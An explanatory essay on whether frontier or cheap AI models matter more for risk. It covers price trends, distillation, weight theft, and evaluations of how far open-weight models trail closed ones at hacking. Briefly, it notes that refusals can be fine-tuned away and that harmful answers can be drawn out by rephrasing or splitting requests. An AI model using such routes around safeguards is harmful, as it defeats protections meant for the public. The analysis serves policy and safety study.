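# Do the most advanced AI models or cheap, widely available ones determine AI's real-world impact?

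## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI systems differ enormously in ability and price. A few very large models can write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision, while many small ones do a single job on a cheap chip. People who study the risks of AI disagree about which kind affects the world more, and therefore about where to focus safety work.

Two cases illustrate the disagreement. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would withhold its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that a guidance module costing roughly $70 keeps an attack drone on the target its pilot chose, even after jamming has cut the radio link.

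Much work on AI safety assumes that models like Mythos matter most for risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) surveys the science for governments, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It covers only "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities", and cites the declaration that governments issued after the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Companies act on the same assumption. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. A few jurisdictions have begun to write such practices into law.

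Bengio and colleagues chose frontier risks because scientific understanding is thinnest there, and they do not argue that these risks are the largest. They leave bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to other bodies, though the 2025 edition covered these. But a report's scope affects which harms get studied. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) acknowledges that military uses of AI carry serious risks and leaves them out, so it would exclude the drone module both because it is a weapon and because it is a simple model.

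### The main terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A model that qualifies in January may be ordinary by December, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computation used to train it. The word "general" excludes narrow systems, which do one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading general model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations try.

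Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters or "weights", until the model does its task well. Whoever has the weights has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and users reach the model only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall it once it is out. "Frontier" thus describes ability and "closed" describes control, although most frontier models today are closed. Open-weight models are no fringe product: they made up more than half of the commercially available models that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted in April 2025. (That is a count of models on offer. It does not reveal how much anyone used them.)

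Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, put filters around it, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Filters, monitoring and bans only work while the developer runs the service, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the downloaded weights, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that they can be removed by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data to adapt a model to a task. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers from closed models by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, but a developer who notices this can respond because it still controls the model.

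Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which passes on much of its ability at lower cost. *Position* (2025) proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to publish a small distilled version, so that outsiders can study it and share what they learn about safety. Diffusion, a broader term, means the spread of a capability to more users through falling cost, open release, copying, or adoption in products and routines. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) suggests that access to powerful models may eventually become as common as owning a computer, after a period in which large developers have a big advantage.

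### Three things called cheap AI

"Cheap AI" is a looser phrase than "frontier model", and writers use it for at least three different things.

Old small models built for one job, such as the Ukrainian guidance module, cost the least. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* puts the module's price at $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical drone that carries it. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets to suit inexpensive chips, and they draw heavily on free computer-vision software, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS. The reason is mostly economic. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told GZERO Media that there is no point in installing something sophisticated and expensive on a machine that flies once.

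Open-weight models some months behind the frontier are general models that can write code, hold a conversation and plan a task. They can do much of what the best closed models could do a short while earlier. The weights are free to download, but running the largest models takes powerful hardware, so using them isn't free for anyone who doesn't already have a server.

People can also get low-cost or free access to closed models, through a chatbot or a subscription. The model itself runs in the developer's data centre and may be expensive, even a frontier model. This complicates the question in the title. If a fraudster writes letters with a free account on a leading chatbot, the case counts for both sides, because a frontier model wrote the letters and cheap access made it available to the fraudster.

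*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that AI as a whole is "no longer one kind of thing", and that the worst a small teaching model can do differs by orders of magnitude from the worst a frontier-scale reasoning model can do. Cheap AI isn't one kind of thing either, which limits what anyone can infer from a single case. If drone modules turn out to have changed the war in Ukraine, that would be strong evidence that a small vision model can matter a great deal. It would be almost no evidence about whether a downloadable language model helps criminals hack hospitals, because the drone module follows a shape across a video image and can't write code.

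The remedies differ as well. A developer can close the account of a fraudster who uses its chatbot. If the same person runs an open-weight model at home, there is no account to close, so defenders have to work through banks, email filters and the victims themselves. The case for relying on better safeguards in closed services is therefore stronger if most AI-assisted fraud runs through those services than if it runs through open-weight models.

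The kinds also differ in how much they depend on the frontier. If every leading laboratory had stopped work a few years ago, Ukrainian engineers could probably still have built a target-tracking module from older free software. Open-weight models depend on the frontier more, because some of their developers distil frontier models and others copy methods that worked there first. Part of these models' impact therefore comes from frontier work, after a delay. How much credit or blame frontier laboratories should get for it is partly a matter of definition, which is one reason two people can look at the same misuse of an open-weight model and each see support for their own view.

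### What "matters most" can mean

There are at least three ways to measure impact, and they can rank the same two systems differently.

The most concrete measure of impact is the harm done so far. It is based on events that have happened, but it leaves out dangers that have yet to arrive. It also needs a baseline. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, though it warns that the figure is hard to estimate, and that sum covers all cybercrime, with or without AI. AI's part is only the harm that criminals could not have done with the tools they already had.

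A second measure is worst plausible harm. Size alone is a poor guide because anyone can imagine a catastrophe, so most analysts weigh the size of a harm by its probability. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A third measure, which should matter most to someone with a budget, is the harm that one more unit of safety effort would prevent. A huge danger may score low on this measure if nobody knows how to reduce it or if many people already work on it.

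An example with invented numbers shows how far these can differ. Suppose criminals with cheap models commit a million frauds a year, costing $500 each, while a frontier model creates a 0.1% chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, which has not happened yet. Spending another $10 million would either prevent a tenth of the frauds or lower the chance of the disaster from 0.1% to 0.099%.

| Measure | Fraud with cheap models | Disaster from a frontier model |
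| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm done so far | $500 million a year | None |
| Worst plausible harm, by size alone | $500 million a year | $1 trillion |
| Worst plausible harm, weighted by its chance | $500 million a year | $1 billion a year |
| Harm prevented by the next $10 million | $50 million | $10 million |

Fraud ranks higher on the first and last rows, and the disaster ranks higher on the two between. The disaster's expected cost, which is its size multiplied by its chance, is twice the fraud's. That result depends on the disaster's yearly chance. If the chance is below 0.05%, the disaster's expected cost drops under $500 million and the fraud ranks higher. The disaster would rank higher on the last row only if its yearly chance were above 0.5% or somebody found a better way to reduce it. Money is also a crude unit for this comparison, because deaths and the collapse of a government have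 no agreed price.

Investigators can roughly count frauds, but there have been no trillion-dollar AI disasters, so any estimate of their probability has to come from arguments about how AI will develop. Much of the dispute is about that probability. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) traces the most urgent disagreements over AI policy to whether AI is a "normal" technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2025 that it is, like electricity, the car and the internet. They expect an early period of accidents before regulation eventually catches up, as it did with American meatpacking and coal mining. Thompson contrasts them with people who expect AI to start improving itself and reach superintelligence. One of these people, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives a 60% chance that AI will cross the threshold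 of self-improvement by 2028.

Clark's figure is the chance of a technical event, and something further would have to happen for it to lead to a disaster. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology might give the hypothetical disaster a one in 100,000 chance each year, for an expected cost of $10 million a year. Someone who expects superintelligence soon might say one in 100, for an expected cost of $10 billion. The two could agree on every known fact about fraud and still differ by a factor of a thousand when they compare it with the disaster. More data on present harms would do little to resolve that disagreement, though it might settle what to do about fraud.

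### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

People can agree that a disaster is likely enough to worry about and still disagree about which models to watch. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists do enormous damage. But she doubts that governments can prevent this for long by keeping most people from getting such AI, basing her doubt on a distinction between two kinds of policy aim.

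A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time. Her example is wanting to know how fast the field is moving towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. Following the few largest and most expensive systems is enough for that purpose. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. The first model to reach that level may be very expensive to build, but later ones will reach it for much less, and any model at that level is good enough for the novice.

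The same policy can work for one target but not the other. Toner thinks export controls on AI chips are useless for stopping someone from putting eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model may require. She compares the problem of fixed capabilities to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

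She considers the objection that defenders could use the newest models against attackers who have only older ones, which would make the frontier matter for fixed capabilities too. She grants that this can work to some extent in some cases, provided defenders put the better model to use before the attackers' model arrives. She treats it as one part of using the "adaptation buffer", her name for the time between when a dangerous capability is first seen and when it becomes widely available.

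Mythos Preview's hacking skill fits both descriptions, at different times. In April 2026 it was a frontier capability, and Anthropic could decide who got to use it. Anthropic expected that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Once they do, the same skill will be a fixed capability available to people Anthropic never approved. For dangers like this one, whether frontier or cheap models matter more depends a good deal on the date and on how quickly frontier capabilities reach cheap models.

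## How a new AI capability becomes cheap

Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain such drops in cost with a one-line model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The model leaves out a lot, but it shows why cheap AI and frontier AI tend to improve together.

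### From money to performance

A developer spends i dollars on computation to train a model. This buys b = f_h(i) arithmetic operations, where f_h describes how much computation the available chips deliver for the money. The trained model's performance is p = f_a(b), where f_a describes the efficiency of the algorithms, or how good a model a given amount of computation produces. Combining the two steps gives p = f_a(f_h(i)).

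The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would cut the cost of reaching that accuracy about 3.6-fold a year (roughly 1.4-fold from chips and 2.5-fold from algorithms), or about 160-fold over four years. The cost actually fell at least 200-fold from 2017 to 2021, so the two trends explain most of the drop.

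Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which researchers can measure directly (for example, as an error rate), from capabilities, which are the real problems a model can solve. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but capabilities are harder to predict and can arrive more suddenly, as when language models became coherent enough to power a chatbot.

Two effects follow from the equation. Suppose a certain level of performance costs $1 billion to train this year. Next year a developer can reach that level for less, so more people can afford it. This is the access effect. A developer who spends $1 billion again next year gets a better model, which is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same upward shift in the curve of performance against investment.

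Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company that builds AI into its products, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, followed by the secondary actor and eventually the individual. They give no figures, so the ones that follow are invented. Capability X costs $1 billion to train at the start, the cost falls fourfold a year, and the three actors have $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 to spend. The large investor reaches Capability X after 20 months, the secondary actor after five years and the individual after just over eight. By then, the large investor's $100 million buys training that would have cost $10 trillion at the start.

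This is the basic reason to expect new dangers to show up first in frontier models, but a narrow model can sometimes be the first to do something dangerous without needing much computation. AlphaFold, a specialised program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could matter a lot for biological weapons.

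### Three tests of whether a lead matters

In the example the large investor stays ahead indefinitely. Whether anyone should care depends on the task, and three tests help to decide.

The first is whether the task has a performance ceiling, a point past which extra ability adds little. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth almost nothing today. Some ceilings are practical. An app that responds to a fixed list of voice commands, for example, gains nothing from recognising rare words. Near a ceiling, the performance effect does little more for the leader while the access effect keeps helping everyone else, so cheap systems catch up.

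The second test is whether the value comes from outperforming an opponent. In direct competition, a small advantage can be enough to win everything. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can exploit price differences before they do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. The leading model could win every time, even after its lead had shrunk to almost nothing.

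The third is whether being first brings advantages that outlast the lead. A company can build its model into software that people already use, which makes switching inconvenient even when a rival's model is just as good. It can also use early profits to expand until its costs are lower than its rivals'. Pilz and colleagues had such commercial advantages in mind, but the test also applies to harm. For example, a spy agency that uses a brief lead to copy a rival's secrets still has them after everyone else's AI has caught up.

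The first two tests can give different answers for the same ability, as chess shows. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a stronger engine is useful against other engines but not against people. They make a similar distinction for misuse. Automating a phishing campaign or reproducing a software vulnerability may take only a fixed level of ability, whereas improvements in an attack's speed or its ability to adapt to an active defender may always help, or their value may depend on being ahead. The tests are therefore better applied to particular tasks than to a whole field such as cybercrime.

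### What it costs to use a capability

The costs described so far are for training, which most users never do. They pay to use a model, directly or through a subscription, and this cost can rise or fall independently of the training cost. A developer may even train a small model for longer than usual, spending more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run.

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about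 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also gives a very rough 5- to 10-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, builds an index from the posted prices of more than 3,000 models, adjusts it for quality, and gets a fall of only about 2.1-fold a year. The choice makes a large difference to a task that costs $100 today:

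| Yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time to fall below $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $7.70 | $0.59 | Between 21 and 22 months |
| 5-fold (low end of Gundlach and colleagues) | $20 | $4 | 34 months |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | $48 | $23 | A little over 6 years |

The estimates probably differ largely because they measure different things. The two faster ones track the price of the cheapest model that can reach a given score, which is the right measure for a buyer who shops around. When Gundlach and colleagues include models that were poor value for their score, the decline is about half as large. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. It shows prices falling by 0.73 a year on a logarithmic scale, and dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination (their questions may have leaked into training data) changes that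 figure by 0.49.

Zhu finds that the price buyers pay per completed task has stopped falling. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and the amount of text they produce has grown faster than the price per unit of text has fallen. The price of a fixed ability could still be falling steeply, because buyers may be getting better answers for their money. Toner's targets are fixed capabilities, so the estimates that hold a benchmark score constant are more relevant to them, and a price drop of between 5-fold and 13-fold a year seems a fair guess. But a benchmark score isn't the same as finished work, and the cost of checking and correcting a model's output may fall more slowly.

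Costs also fall faster for newer capabilities. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. A $100 task that AI has only just become able to do would therefore fall below $1 some months sooner than the top row of the table implies, while one that AI first managed two years ago would take about three more years, even if the decline slowed no further.

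How much of this comes from better algorithms matters for the future, because competition can only reduce profit margins so far. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues look at open-weight models, which any company can host and which therefore sell for little more than they cost to run. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they attribute about a threefold fall in price each year to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines their estimate with three that concern training to get about 2.5-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method that puts many benchmarks on one scale, and found rates higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. Algorithms alone would probably still make a fixed capability several times cheaper every two years.

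The newest capabilities are getting more expensive, even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question. A new capability may therefore be too expensive at first for most people, including most criminals, even if the developer would sell it to anyone.

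Cheap models can be closed as well as open. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than it seems, because those companies are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance. Both models in the GPQA example came from OpenAI. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that as of November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at most low and middling prices, and closed models were ahead mainly at the highest prices.

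### Routes that skip the cost curve

Nearly everyone relies on a model that somebody else paid to train, unlike the three actors in the example, who can only use models they have trained themselves. Open release, distillation and theft can all put a capability outside the original developer's control.

Open release is the simplest way for a capability to become cheap. When Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, it had already paid for the training, and everyone else only had to pay to run the model. If the large investor in the example did the same with Capability X, the individual would have it that day instead of more than six years later.

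A copier can distill a strong model through the developer's own service by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this, though the developer can watch for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. Because distillation needs an existing model to copy, it can keep a follower close behind the frontier but is much less useful for overtaking it.

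Developers also distil their own large models into small ones that are cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as part of algorithmic progress and suggest it as one possible reason why prices have fallen fastest at high levels of performance. Some of the measured fall in prices therefore comes from copying frontier models. If frontier work stopped, prices might fall more slowly than these estimates indicate.

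A thief who steals a model's weights gets the whole model immediately, without the developer's filters and monitoring. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, and a state that steals one has little reason to share it, so theft may spread a capability to only one more actor. Methods can also leak, most often when employees change companies.

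### Whether small models catch up

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the leader keeps its advantage unless something like a ceiling intervenes. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that diminishing returns will have much the same effect as a ceiling. The argument concerns "loss", a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Loss falls towards a floor L₀ as computation C increases:

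L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

With the paper's α of 0.155, ten times as much computation removes only about 30% of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left, which is a smaller amount.

The paper compares a leading developer with a "meek" one. Both start with a training budget of $1,000, and both benefit as chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold each year. The meek developer's budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's grows about 3.6-fold a year. On these figures, the performance gap between their models peaks after a little over three years, when the leader is spending about 70 times as much as the meek developer. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap is less than half what it was at the peak.

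People who only want to run a model catch up faster. If the cost of use falls tenfold, they can afford a model ten times larger, which takes about a hundred times as much computation to train. This continues until they can afford the best model available. The evidence for all this is thin. By 2025, the gap on one benchmark between the best models and those within a fixed price range had narrowed remarkably. A comparison by model size was inconclusive, and if anything that gap was constant or growing.

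Higher spending by the leading AI companies widens their lead for a while, but it doesn't refute the meek-models argument. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in 2023. (These sums cover all computing and infrastructure, not just training.) The meek-models calculation already assumes growth of about this size, and the gap in loss still closes.

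Secrecy is a bigger problem for the calculation, which also assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) evaluated how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original argument, accept that secret methods could slow the catch-up substantially, but maintain that it still happens in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

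*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers some evidence that proprietary techniques matter less for advancing the frontier than for building small models that perform well for their size. Proprietary and shared techniques contribute about equally to those gains in efficiency. If that is right, secrecy may affect who sells the best cheap models more than who has the strongest model.

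The bigger weakness is that loss may be the wrong measure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the usual loss figure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* leaves open whether its argument applies to models that learn from such training or from data they generate themselves, because these models can go beyond imitating human text. It makes a similar exception for competition, where an adversary looks for the situations its opponent handles badly.

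Fogelson and colleagues turn these doubts into a general result. They imagine two developers whose computation grows exponentially at different rates, and ask whether the gap between them on some measure of performance eventually shrinks to zero. If the measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the gap always shrinks to zero. If the measure has no limit, as with the length of task that a model can complete, the gap disappears only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is extremely slow. This condition requires the measure to grow in a reasonably regular way.

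The gap between cheap and frontier models can shrink when measured by failure rate but grow when measured by the length of task they can complete. Suppose every step of a task has to go right, and a cheap model fails on 1% of steps while a frontier model fails on 0.1%. The cheap model has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and the frontier model one of about 690. Some years later, the cheap model's failure rate has fallen to 0.1% and the frontier model's to 0.001%. The difference between the failure rates has shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.1. But the frontier model now has an even chance of completing a task of about 69,000 steps, compared with 690 for the cheap model, so its advantage in task length has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold.

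A programmer who checks the work every few hours will eventually see little difference between these models, but one who wants to hand over a month's work will see a growing difference. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect capabilities to spread widely in some fields and stay concentrated in others. They also warn that frontier models may increase their lead for a long time even where the gap eventually closes. Someone who can download a model avoids much of that wait, because they only need a developer to release a comparable one, which has often taken less than a year.

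## How many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Most estimates of the lag between closed frontier models and open-weight ones fall between three and ten months. Much of the variation comes from different choices about what to count.

### Counting the months

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same test. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 reached o1-preview's scores on several tests, so the lag on those tests was 4.3 months.

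Two models rarely get the same score, so the estimated lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The lag is five months when measured from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight when measured from GPT-5. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, so the order of the three models is also uncertain.

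This kind of lag measures how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the best open-weight models are now. It doesn't measure how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calls the first the backward-looking gap and the second the forward-looking gap, and notes that the second has to be forecast.

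A lag of a few months can coincide with a large gap in capability. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Lags measured between release dates also understate the closed developers' lead. Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Counting from the end of training would therefore make the published lags longer, by weeks in some cases and months in others. This matters less for misuse, because criminals can't use an unreleased model unless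 they steal it.

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points on its index. Its 2026 estimate was four months. To calculate that figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

The estimated lag depends a good deal on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the first figure is an average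 over almost three years and the second over only five months.

Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. Across nine public and eight private benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. These figures measure how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each of a series of scores, usually set five percentage points apart. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.

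A US government assessment shows the same problem. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, closed models from April and May. That would make the lag two months at most. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out. But on CAISI's own private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

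On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software, they scored 75.3% and 81.0%. Both models scored above 95% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, so those tests are too easy to measure the lag. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag six months.

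It is hard to tell whether the general lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues think it moves in cycles, in which one laboratory opens a new era and the others work out how it was done. By their measure, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each of three eras, though three eras are little evidence for a trend. Their figure for o1-preview is about twice the 4.3 months given earlier because, on their tests, the original R1 fell short and only the updated version of May 2025 caught up. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

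These estimates all concern the strongest open-weight models, which most people don't own the hardware to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for such cards match the frontier within a year. So a fraudster with a gaming computer is probably some months behind one who rents a server, although the estimate is more than a year old.

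### Hacking

Government testers have looked especially closely at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the fullest study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, with a series of older closed models.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen were suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 to an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four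 months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", in which the attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 slightly more efficiently than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking even when it was new.

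Combining the two parts, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. When a model stalls, it is unclear whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

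The open-weight models were also much cheaper than the closed models they matched:

| Cost at advertised prices | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per narrow task | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |
| Per 100-million-token network run | $46 | $85 | $1.19 | $85 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much as Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. These comparisons slightly overstate the open-weight models' cost advantage, since closed models get cheaper too and a buyer in July 2026 could choose one released after the previous November. But V4-Pro's cost advantage is probably much larger than the overstatement.

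A low price can partly make up for a lag, because it lets users buy more tokens. A Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months. Lyptus measures ability by how long a task would take a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The length of task that models can manage has recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens gave the same gain as about ten months of progress. If open-weight models respond to more tokens in the same way, an attacker who can wait could sometimes make up the whole lag. V4-Pro did poorly in the simulated network even with 100 million tokens, which suggests that this won't work for every model or every task.

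Two other estimates are close to AISI's. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. In October 2026, Epoch AI applied its index method to hacking tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model by then, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 successor GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

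| What was tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Nine public benchmarks | Best available, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Best available, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI's tests of general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
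| Epoch AI's comparison for consumer graphics cards | Models small enough to fit | 12 months or less |
| CAISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Lyptus's hacking tasks | Open models, early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Barry's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

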